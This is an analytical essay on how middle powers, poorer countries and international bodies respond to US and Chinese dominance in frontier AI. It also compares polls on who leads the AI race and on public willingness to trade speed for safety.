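| Build frontier AI at home | France | Independence | High costs and a second-rate product |

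Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it, so the claim that nobody can stockpile AI is true only of models that run on a company's own servers. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, discusses Chinese open-weight models that users can adapt to local languages and run without an enormous data centre. A downloaded model would keep working after a diplomatic crisis, though it would gradually fall behind newer models.

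How much that matters depends on whether second-best AI is good enough, which Winter-Levy and Leicht treat as the most important uncertainty for all three strategies. Last year's model is probably fine for translating documents or running a tax office, but it may not be good enough to defend a power grid against a hacker with this year's model. The supply of new Chinese models isn't guaranteed either. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced AI.

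Middle powers also have things to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs and that the United States can't quickly copy. Germany, Japan and South Korea are strong in robotics or advanced manufacturing, which will matter more if putting AI to use becomes the hard part. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht considers whether countries that expect to lose from AI might withhold ASML's machines to slow everyone down. He calls this a "desperation move", and Washington would surely see it as hostile.

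Leicht and Ball (2026) are more hopeful about adoption. In *The Race Worth Winning*, they argue that middle powers can compete with the superpowers, and even lead them, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. But a country that reorganises its ministries around foreign AI has more to lose if the supplier withdraws. So this advice works best for countries that have already secured access or have something the supplier needs.

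In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House recommends "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. Brookings, in Washington, suggests that middle powers commit to buying from one another so that their AI companies have dependable customers. It warns that Europe and Japan might otherwise fall too far behind to catch up.

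Some of the most detailed advice to middle powers comes from American institutions, including Carnegie, where Winter-Levy and Leicht work. Winter-Levy and Leicht advise Washington to make alliance attractive so that it can maximise its market share, revenue and leverage over AI's development, and to stop threatening to withhold technology in unrelated disputes. A French or Indian strategist might accept their whole diagnosis and still not want to help the United States gain that leverage.

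### From Helsinki to Paris to London

In autumn 2026, several governments outside the two AI superpowers pressed for closer international oversight of frontier AI. On September 21, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 18 other countries, including Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories wanted compulsory testing before companies release new models. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

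This resembles the impartial international bodies that Dafoe favours, and it faces the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified, that inspectors might learn too much. Accepting inspections of frontier AI is also easier for Norway than it would be for the United States or China, which have nearly all of it.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought companies into the discussion with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which he announced on November 9. It commits developers to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use matters if AI starts doing AI research, because a system could then become dangerous before anyone outside the company had heard of it. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Governments and developers both promised to work towards common testing methods and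 to share warnings about serious incidents.

Reports differ on who signed the Paris declaration on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The US government did not, although its Treasury secretary joined the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

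The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The call sets no shared limit on risk, and developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate". Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. This would be a serious threat to companies if the whole European Union did it, but one country acting alone might lose access to the AI it needs.

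Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, was more worried about AI that improves itself. Speaking to a committee of MPs on November 30, he said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could build its successors without human control. His proposed line in the sand was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

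- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes the Group of 20 (G20), which includes the United States, China and India, will agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. He also asked Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, to publish the warning it had given him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods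 and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

This puts Burnham closer to the AI researchers who fear an intelligence explosion than to strategists who ask which country will win. He also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, which implies that neither the companies nor the machines should. Britain's expertise in testing AI gives it some influence. In September, Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. That role may be difficult for Britain because it is Winter-Levy and Leicht's leading example of a country tying itself to American AI. They note that in December 2025 Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food standards.

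### Left out of the benefits and the decisions

Poorer countries have a more basic complaint, which is that they have been left out of discussions about AI. According to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, he said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Power used to move between countries, he said, but it was now moving from states to a few companies and individuals. Three-quarters of the mostly North American specialists surveyed by CFR also expected non-state actors to gain leverage.

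They disagree more about the remedy. Guterres wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, but reports differ on how soon he wants it. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, says he asked governments to "begin discussions", while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he urged them to develop the framework within a year. President Trump, by contrast, had gathered technology executives in Washington in September to sign an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

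Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often have no voice in the rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Such a switch would protect Barbados from AI it had bought, but it wouldn't stop an agent running on servers in another country. To stop that agent, Barbados would need help from the company or its home government.

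Leaders of larger developing countries have made similar arguments. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a Paris summit in February 2025 that AI governance must include access for the Global South, which lacks computing power, talent, data and money. In July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, which says that stronger oversight shouldn't widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

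Access can mean being able to use AI or being able to produce it, however, and *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) argues that the important inequality is now in who can produce it. A country where everyone has a good chatbot could still have no influence over what the chatbot does. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of chips, which would help but probably wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model. Language is another problem. A UN scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African ones and Caribbean creoles. One response is AfriqueQwen-14B, a Chinese open-weight model that a Nigerian-led research group in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages.

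China has noticed the demand, and in Shanghai Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, AI centres with six regional and international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also celebrated the launch of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A thousand training places a year is small for the whole developing world, but Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks offers like these matter more to countries without frontier labs than Washington realises. Schaefer won't believe that WAICO is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins.

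Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns that countries that build on Chinese AI may come to depend on Chinese cloud services, digital identity systems and technical standards, and that Beijing could use this dependence for political leverage. He acknowledges that many developing countries have welcomed WAICO, including Indonesia, which usually tries to stay neutral. His warning is reasonable, but Winter-Levy and Leicht describe much the same danger in relying on the United States. Taking offers from both sides may be the safest way for Indonesia to avoid depending on either.

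The views of presidents and UN officials are a poor substitute for those of independent experts from these countries. Leaders who want chips, training and money have a reason to emphasise their countries' exclusion, and Guterres has long argued that the UN should lead on AI. An engineer in Nairobi or a defence analyst in Delhi might be more interested in how AI affects a local rival, or might not expect AGI.

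## Who do people think is ahead in AI, and how much do they want to lead?

Pollsters have now measured views of AI in dozens of countries, and political leaders don't always share their citizens' views. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when two polling organisations asked Americans in June 2026 whether it already does, they got opposite answers. In most of the other countries polled, more people think China is ahead than think the US is, though overall they trust Chinese AI less than American AI. The questions were about AI in general, so people who care a lot about leading may have no opinion about AGI.

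### How much do Americans want to lead?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people conducted that spring. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose at least 6, while about 15 percent chose 4 or less. The figures were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, with 38 percent choosing 10 and 72 percent choosing at least 6.

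RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race America must win, but the answers don't quite support that. Respondents didn't have to choose between leading in AI and other things they might want, such as cheaper electricity or fewer accidents. And someone who wants America to be first may not want the "global AI dominance" the administration seeks.

In RAND's survey, people who said they knew more about AI applications such as ChatGPT rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But they were hardly more worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that people want America to lead mostly because of the technology's promise, while their worry about China comes from broader attitudes to the country. This is plausible, though people rated their own familiarity, and an enthusiast might both read more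 about AI and want their country to excel at it. The worry also didn't stop Americans from using Chinese AI. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025.

A year later, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. The strongest answer, "extremely important", was chosen by 22 percent, while 37 percent chose 10 in RAND's survey, but the scales are too different to show that enthusiasm fell.

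The gaps between groups were large:

| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 29% |

Young adults were the only age group in which more people dismissed leadership than strongly wanted it. They may doubt that AI will do them much good. In a separate 2025 poll by Public First, a London research firm, the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who expected AI to improve society was 4 points higher than the share who expected it to make society worse. A year later, the pessimists were ahead by 13 points (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). Older Americans also remember the Cold War, which could make any contest with a communist power seem more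 urgent. Neither poll tested these explanations.

The party gap may be related to President Trump, who has made dominance in AI an official goal. For *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 2,148 adults about technology more generally in July 2025. Sixty-eight percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats said that maintaining America's technological edge was a very important goal in relations with China. That 11-point gap is about half the size of Pew's. Democrats may be more supportive of a technological lead when the question doesn't mention AI, although the two questions also differ in other ways. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead in a September 2026 Politico poll.

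People can want a technological edge over China and still want to avoid conflict with it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 62 percent of Americans considered it very important to avoid a military conflict with China, slightly more than the 58 percent who said the same of the technological edge. Fifty-three percent preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power, up from 40 percent in 2024. But 68 percent wanted to ban American companies from selling sensitive technology to China. Democrats' support for that ban had dropped from 78 to 56 percent in a year, so it may lose its bipartisan support.

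Many Americans also expect poorer countries to fall further behind. In Pew Research Center's survey, 51 percent said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, 7 percent said it would narrow it, 16 percent expected little difference, and 25 percent weren't sure. College graduates were more likely than others to expect a wider gap (62 versus 46 percent) and to want America to lead (50 versus 39 percent), so at least 12 percent of graduates held both views.

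### Is America ahead? Two polls disagree

| | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Interviews June 22–28, 2026 | Results published June 15, 2026 |
| The United States is ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China is ahead | 36% | 24% |
| The two are about equal | 18% | No such answer reported |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

Pew found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is ahead in AI as to say the United States is, while Public First found that they are twice as likely to say the United States is ahead. Chance can't explain the difference, because Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, or about 1,200 per country if it divided them evenly, and random samples this large usually give results within about three points of the true figures. Timing probably doesn't explain it either, because nothing in the news that spring or summer seems big enough to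 have changed so many minds.

The answer options matter more. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), respondents could say that the two countries were "about equally advanced" or that they were not sure. Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, reports three figures for Americans from Public First. These add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an "equal" answer, so people who thought the race was close apparently had to pick one country or say they didn't know. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, observes that many people in American polls on AI choose a middle answer when one is offered.

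But the missing option can't explain the whole difference. Suppose that all of the 18 percent who told Pew "equal" had instead chosen the United States, and that the whole eight-point difference in unsure answers had gone there too. America's share would rise from 12 to 38 percent, still 13 points below Public First's figure. China would remain at 36 percent, 12 points above Public First's figure. Even on these assumptions, which favour America as much as possible, about one American in eight seems to have switched their answer from one country to the other.

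The two samples might contain different kinds of people. Pew's panel is a probability sample recruited from randomly chosen home addresses, whereas Public First probably used an online opt-in panel. In a different survey from 2026, Public First applied standard checks for online panels, excluding people who rushed, gave the same answer to every item, failed attention checks or wrote answers that looked automated. People who join opt-in panels may use AI more than average and know the American products better.

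Pew Research Center's figures suggest that this wouldn't explain the difference either. Sixteen percent of chatbot users thought America was ahead, compared with 9 percent of non-users, but 36 percent of both groups chose China. Men and Republicans were the most likely to choose America, at 18 and 17 percent, but more of them still chose China. Even in an online sample of only chatbot users or only men, far fewer than 51 percent would probably choose America. The panels would have to differ in some way that Pew's breakdown doesn't capture.

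The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the question and what came before it. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in "developing" AI. Dahlkamp says Public First's respondents judged which country was the dominant AI superpower. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) describes the same poll as a judgement of "AI capability and innovation". A respondent might think China's research is more advanced but America, the home of ChatGPT, dominates the market. Public First also asked whose AI models people trusted. If it asked this first, respondents may have had American products in mind when they chose a leader.

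These are guesses. To separate the effect of wording from that of recruitment, a poll would have to ask each question to a random half of the same sample. Pew's sampling makes its results a better guide to American adults as a whole. Its most informative result may be that half of them named neither country as the leader. In the same month, President Trump said, "We are leading China by a lot." People could cite Public First's poll as proof that Americans agree with him, or Pew's as proof that they don't.

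### Ahead, but not trusted

Public First polled eight richer countries and seven emerging economies, and GZERO Media (2026) lists all 15. More people put the United States ahead of China in AI in only four countries, which were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. In the other 11, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Brazil and Nigeria, more people put China ahead. Only 23 percent of Germans chose the United States.

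In each of the four countries for which Wilkins reports figures, less than half of respondents chose China, although The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes the result across the 11 countries as "a clear majority" for China. China leads the United States by a wide margin in all four, but about a third of Canadian and French respondents chose neither country.

The table compares these figures with a question that Pew asked in early 2025, about whether people trusted each government to regulate AI effectively.

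| Country | US ahead | China ahead | Trusts US to regulate AI | Trusts China to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 44% | 13% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% | 17% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 21% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 37% | 24% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 24% | 38% |

In Canada, France and Britain, the country that more people think is ahead in AI is the one that fewer people trust. Mexicans put China first on both AI leadership and trust. Public First found a similar split when it asked about trust in each country's AI models. Chen reports that Japan had the highest net trust (the share who trusted its models minus the share who distrusted them) at +22, followed by the United States at +16, while China came tenth at −8.

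Public First polled Americans but didn't poll anyone in China. This probably had only a small effect on the comparison, even though people tended to trust models from their own country most. If each of the 15 countries counts equally and every American trusted American models, those models would still average +10 across the other 14. If China were added as a sixteenth country and everyone there trusted Chinese models, China's score would rise only to about −1.

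The Next Web reports that 19 percent of non-Americans distrusted American models, but most of them used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. More than three-quarters of all respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. People who use models they distrust seem to have much the same problem as the middle powers that Winter-Levy and Leicht describe, which need AI from a supplier they would rather not depend on.

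*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries. The median share of people who trusted their own country on AI was 55 percent, compared with 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. People thus trusted the EU, which is better known for regulating AI than for building it, almost as much as their own governments. A plan for international rules might attract more public support abroad if it came from Brussels rather than Washington or Beijing. This would work less well in Latin America, since only 26 percent of Brazilians and 31 percent of Argentinians trusted the EU on AI.

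Trust in China varied widely between countries, despite the low median. Sixty-four percent of Indonesians and 57 percent of South Africans trusted China to regulate AI, larger shares than trusted the United States. In Nigeria, 79 percent trusted China and the same share trusted the United States. Only 7 percent of Japanese respondents trusted China. Younger adults trusted China more than older ones did in 19 of the countries, which might gradually help China.

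Pew repeated the question in a survey of 37 countries between February and June 2026. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) names Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem as places where people trusted China more than the US. None of them was in the 2025 survey, so their answers don't show that trust in China has risen. But they suggest that the 2025 survey made China look less trusted than it is worldwide, because ten of its 25 countries were European.

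Some people would rather rely on neither power. In Singapore, where Public First found that more people put China ahead than the United States, RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports low confidence in both countries on AI. Residents had more faith in Singapore's own government, universities and armed forces. Other AI risks also concern people more than great-power rivalry does. Just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalry, and GZERO Media lists lost jobs, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors among their most common fears.

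### What do people in China think?

The polls about who is ahead don't cover the Chinese public. Public First didn't survey people in China, and Pew asked only Americans about leadership. Other pollsters have asked people in China about AI itself. Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West* (2025) reports a poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 87 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, 9 points more than two years earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, also places China among the countries more optimistic about AI.

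An American who strongly wants the US to lead may still be nervous about AI, and a Chinese respondent who trusts AI may not care which country is first. Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell a pollster. If the 87 percent figure is roughly right, though, that trust could help China achieve the wide adoption that Ding considers most important, because people who trust AI are probably quicker to accept it in their offices, schools and hospitals.

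### Do the answers reflect AI or the two countries?

Neither country was clearly ahead on every measure when the pollsters asked. SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) reports that Stanford's index, published in April, found America's lead almost gone. According to Digital Today's account of the index, American and Chinese models were taking turns at the top of the benchmarks. The United States led in investment, infrastructure and chips, and China in patents, scientific papers and robots. Only 18 percent of Americans told Pew that the two countries were "about equally advanced" in developing AI, which was arguably the most accurate answer. American companies have since released much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra in September, so the spring figures are a poor guide to who is ahead now.

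If most people don't follow benchmarks, they may be judging AI by how they feel about the United States and China. Poushter and colleagues found that people who viewed a country favourably were much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57 percent of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. The figures for trust in China were 55 and 21 percent.

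China's reputation has also improved while America's has worsened. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In most countries, more people viewed China favourably than viewed the United States favourably. The United States was more popular in only six, including India and Japan, where more people also told Public First that America was ahead in AI than said China was. In Canada and Mexico, more people preferred China and more said it was ahead. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Canadians who viewed the United States favourably fell from 57 to 33 percent, while the share who viewed China favourably rose from 14 to 44 percent.

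This pattern could arise because liking a country makes its technology look better, or because Chinese AI has impressed people and improved their opinion of China. Other events have also affected both countries' reputations. Schulman and colleagues found that confidence in the American president fell sharply after Trump returned to office, and AI was probably a minor reason for that. Brazil fits the pattern less well, because Brazilians had about equally favourable views of the two countries in 2026, but more of them put China ahead in AI.

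Popularity alone doesn't explain the answers about trust as easily. In 2025 Canadians viewed the two countries equally favourably, but in Pew's survey that spring almost twice as many trusted the United States to regulate AI as trusted China (33 to 17 percent). A year later China was more popular than America in most of the countries Pew surveyed, but Public First's respondents still trusted American models more. One possible reason is the belief that the American government respects personal freedom more than the Chinese government does. Schulman and colleagues found that more people still hold this belief, although the gap is shrinking.

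Americans' answers partly reflect how confident they are in their own country. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell the Chicago Council that the United States was stronger than China militarily and economically, and to tell Pew that it was ahead in AI. But even among Republicans, more said China was ahead in AI (30 percent) than said the United States was (17 percent). Some people may have chosen China out of fear, which can easily make a rival seem stronger than it is. Few can have chosen it out of affection, since only 13 percent of Americans trusted China to regulate AI in 2025.

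## Would people accept slower AI or a treaty if a rival might gain?

Most Americans who want their country to lead in AI also tell pollsters they would accept slower progress in return for safety. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technological competition, asked a nationally representative sample of American adults about both goals. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A year later, 77 percent told Pew Research Center that leading was at least somewhat important.

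But 80 percent also wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine percent put speed first, even if that meant weaker rules, and 11 percent were unsure. At least 59 percent must have wanted both the lead and the rules.

Respondents could easily choose that combination because the question didn't state that slower development would make America lose its lead. It also didn't specify which rules would be kept, so some may have pictured a privacy law that would hardly delay a frontier lab. But most were aware of rivals, since 85 percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI had already begun.

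Support for keeping the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents. Trust in AI made more difference than party. Thirty percent of those who favoured the rules trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56 percent of those who favoured speed.

Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarises the new results on use, trust, training and jobs, but gives no new figures for safety rules, allies or weapons, so the latest published figures on those subjects are from 2025, before the AI incidents of summer 2026. A large shift towards favouring faster AI development seems unlikely, because trust in AI was still low and people had become less optimistic about its effects on jobs and the economy.

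### When the question mentions China

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, used wording close to Gallup's. Eighty-six percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it.

Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, with four options. Thirty percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent chose to slow down. The other 23 percent picked one of the two remaining options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

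A December 2025 Fox News poll, conducted jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development that manages risks and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. Women, Democrats and voters under 30 were the most likely to choose it, but it had majority support in every group.

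In April 2026, the American polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. A majority said they would, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

| Poll | What caution might cost | For caution | For speed or against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
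| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | A rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Possibly the lead itself | A majority | A minority |

Naming China doubles support for speed, if the Fox and Gallup results are comparable, but caution still has far more support. Fox gave voters a reason for each choice but didn't say that the US would fall behind if it was careful. Only Change Research explicitly asked people to accept that risk. Republicans were less willing than others to accept the trade-off, though more of them still favoured regulation than opposed it. When Change Research had asked a year earlier about American companies becoming less competitive globally, majorities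 of both parties' supporters backed stricter rules.

"The lead in AI" can also mean different things to different people. One voter may imagine a Chinese chatbot at the top of a ranking, while Aschenbrenner would imagine a Chinese army with weapons decades ahead of America's. Someone could accept the first and still be horrified by the second, so these polls are better evidence of what people think about the AI they know than about AGI.

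The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between September 24 and 28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

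Respondents then rated several priorities for the government. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Because people rated each goal separately, the results rank their concerns but don't show which goal they would choose if two conflicted. Someone who cares more about human control than about China might still think that beating China is the best way to keep control.

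### Does support survive counterarguments?

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives survey respondents a briefing and a series of arguments, because ordinary polls question people before they have heard the other side. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it asked 1,202 adults from opt-in panels whether AI programs should pass safety tests before anyone uses them for decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical treatment.

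One argument for testing was that caution is better than cleaning up "a huge mess later", even if it slows some innovation, and that it would make people more confident in American AI products. Eighty-four percent found this convincing. Sixty percent were convinced by an opposing argument that so much caution would hurt innovation and deprive people of some of AI's benefits. At least 44 percent must have found both convincing, either because they were open to both sides or because they tend to agree with whatever argument they are shown.

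After reading five arguments on each side, 79 percent of respondents favoured mandatory testing, including 84 percent of Republicans, 81 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents. This suggests that support for safety rules can withstand counterarguments. But none of the five opposing arguments mentioned China, the objection politicians raise most often. The proposal also concerned fairly ordinary software, so the result is limited evidence of support for slowing frontier AI.

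Most Americans say they are concerned about China's progress in AI when asked about it. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, asked how concerning it was that adversaries "like China, could be winning the race on artificial intelligence", and 33 percent said very concerning and 36 percent somewhat concerning (TechNet 2025). The wording encourages worry, and respondents could express it without having to give anything up.

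Another result in TechNet's poll shows how appeals to competition can help win support for a policy. Sixty-nine percent agreed that a single national AI standard was important so that companies would have clear rules and the country would stay competitive. Many people would probably favor clear rules, competitiveness or both without having a view on whether the federal government should override the states.

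Fear of China does not seem to have made many Americans want faster AI. In June 2026, three times as many Americans told Pew that China was ahead in AI as said their own country was. Three months later, only 8 percent told AP-NORC that American AI was developing too slowly. The two polls had different samples, but most people who think China is ahead apparently don't want to speed up, though a minority of them may well want to.

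### Superintelligence and agreements with other countries

In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent believed humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

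A voter could oppose companies building superintelligence without quite supporting a ban, since they might want the government to build it or think a law against it would be useless. The question also didn't mention rivals. Still, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement asked for a ban until there was strong public support for building superintelligence, and 58 percent opposition suggests that the public is far from that. The institute has an interest in results like these. It published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an earlier survey of 2,000 adults, in the same month as the statement and about two weeks after the survey's interviews ended.

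Voters are more divided on working with other countries. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 51 percent chose coordinating and 49 percent chose acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

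Gallup's respondents seemed much more interested in cooperation. Forty-two percent wanted to advance AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a smaller group of the closest allies, and only 14 percent alone. Even among Republicans, just 19 percent wanted to work alone.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gallup asked about developing AI with friendly countries, while Fox asked about regulating it with "other countries", which might include China. A Republican could sensibly want to build AI with Britain and Japan but not want any other country to influence American law. Gallup's result is therefore very weak evidence about whether people would support a treaty, since developing AI with allies may be a way to win the race.

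A treaty that restrained the most capable systems would need China's participation, and few Americans expect AI to improve relations with China. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 5 percent of citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on those relations over the next decade, based on a nationally representative survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026. In the detailed results, 43 percent expected a negative effect, 22 percent expected good and bad in equal measure, and 30 percent weren't sure. People who expect relations to get worse may doubt that a treaty is possible, or think it more necessary.

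Pollsters would have to describe a specific treaty to find out whether Americans would accept it. People would probably care more about whether inspectors could catch cheating and whether China had already signed than about the general idea of coordination. The same applies in other countries. Poushter and colleagues found that many people abroad trust the European Union to regulate AI, but trusting a regulator is different from agreeing to stop building something that a neighbouring country might build.

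### If others build the weapons first

The clearest evidence that a rival's behaviour changes people's minds concerns weapons. Gallup and SCSP asked Americans whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and then asked them to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report the results:

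| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of other countries | 39% | 48% |
| Other countries develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Opinion shifted from a 9-point majority against the weapons to a 21-point majority in favour. This is an example of the security dilemma, and every country's citizens could reason the same way. If Americans and Chinese would both rather not have the weapons but would build them once the other side did, a rumour that the other side was building them would be enough for either government to win public support.

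Many Americans would be receptive to that rumour, since 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. The same thing could happen to support for slower AI if China clearly pulled ahead. Weapons are a special case, though, because the danger of being unarmed is easier to picture than the danger of having the second-best AI model.

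Support for military AI also has limits. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans. The poll was conducted in February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Some people who told Gallup they would support autonomous weapons may have assumed a person would still give the order.

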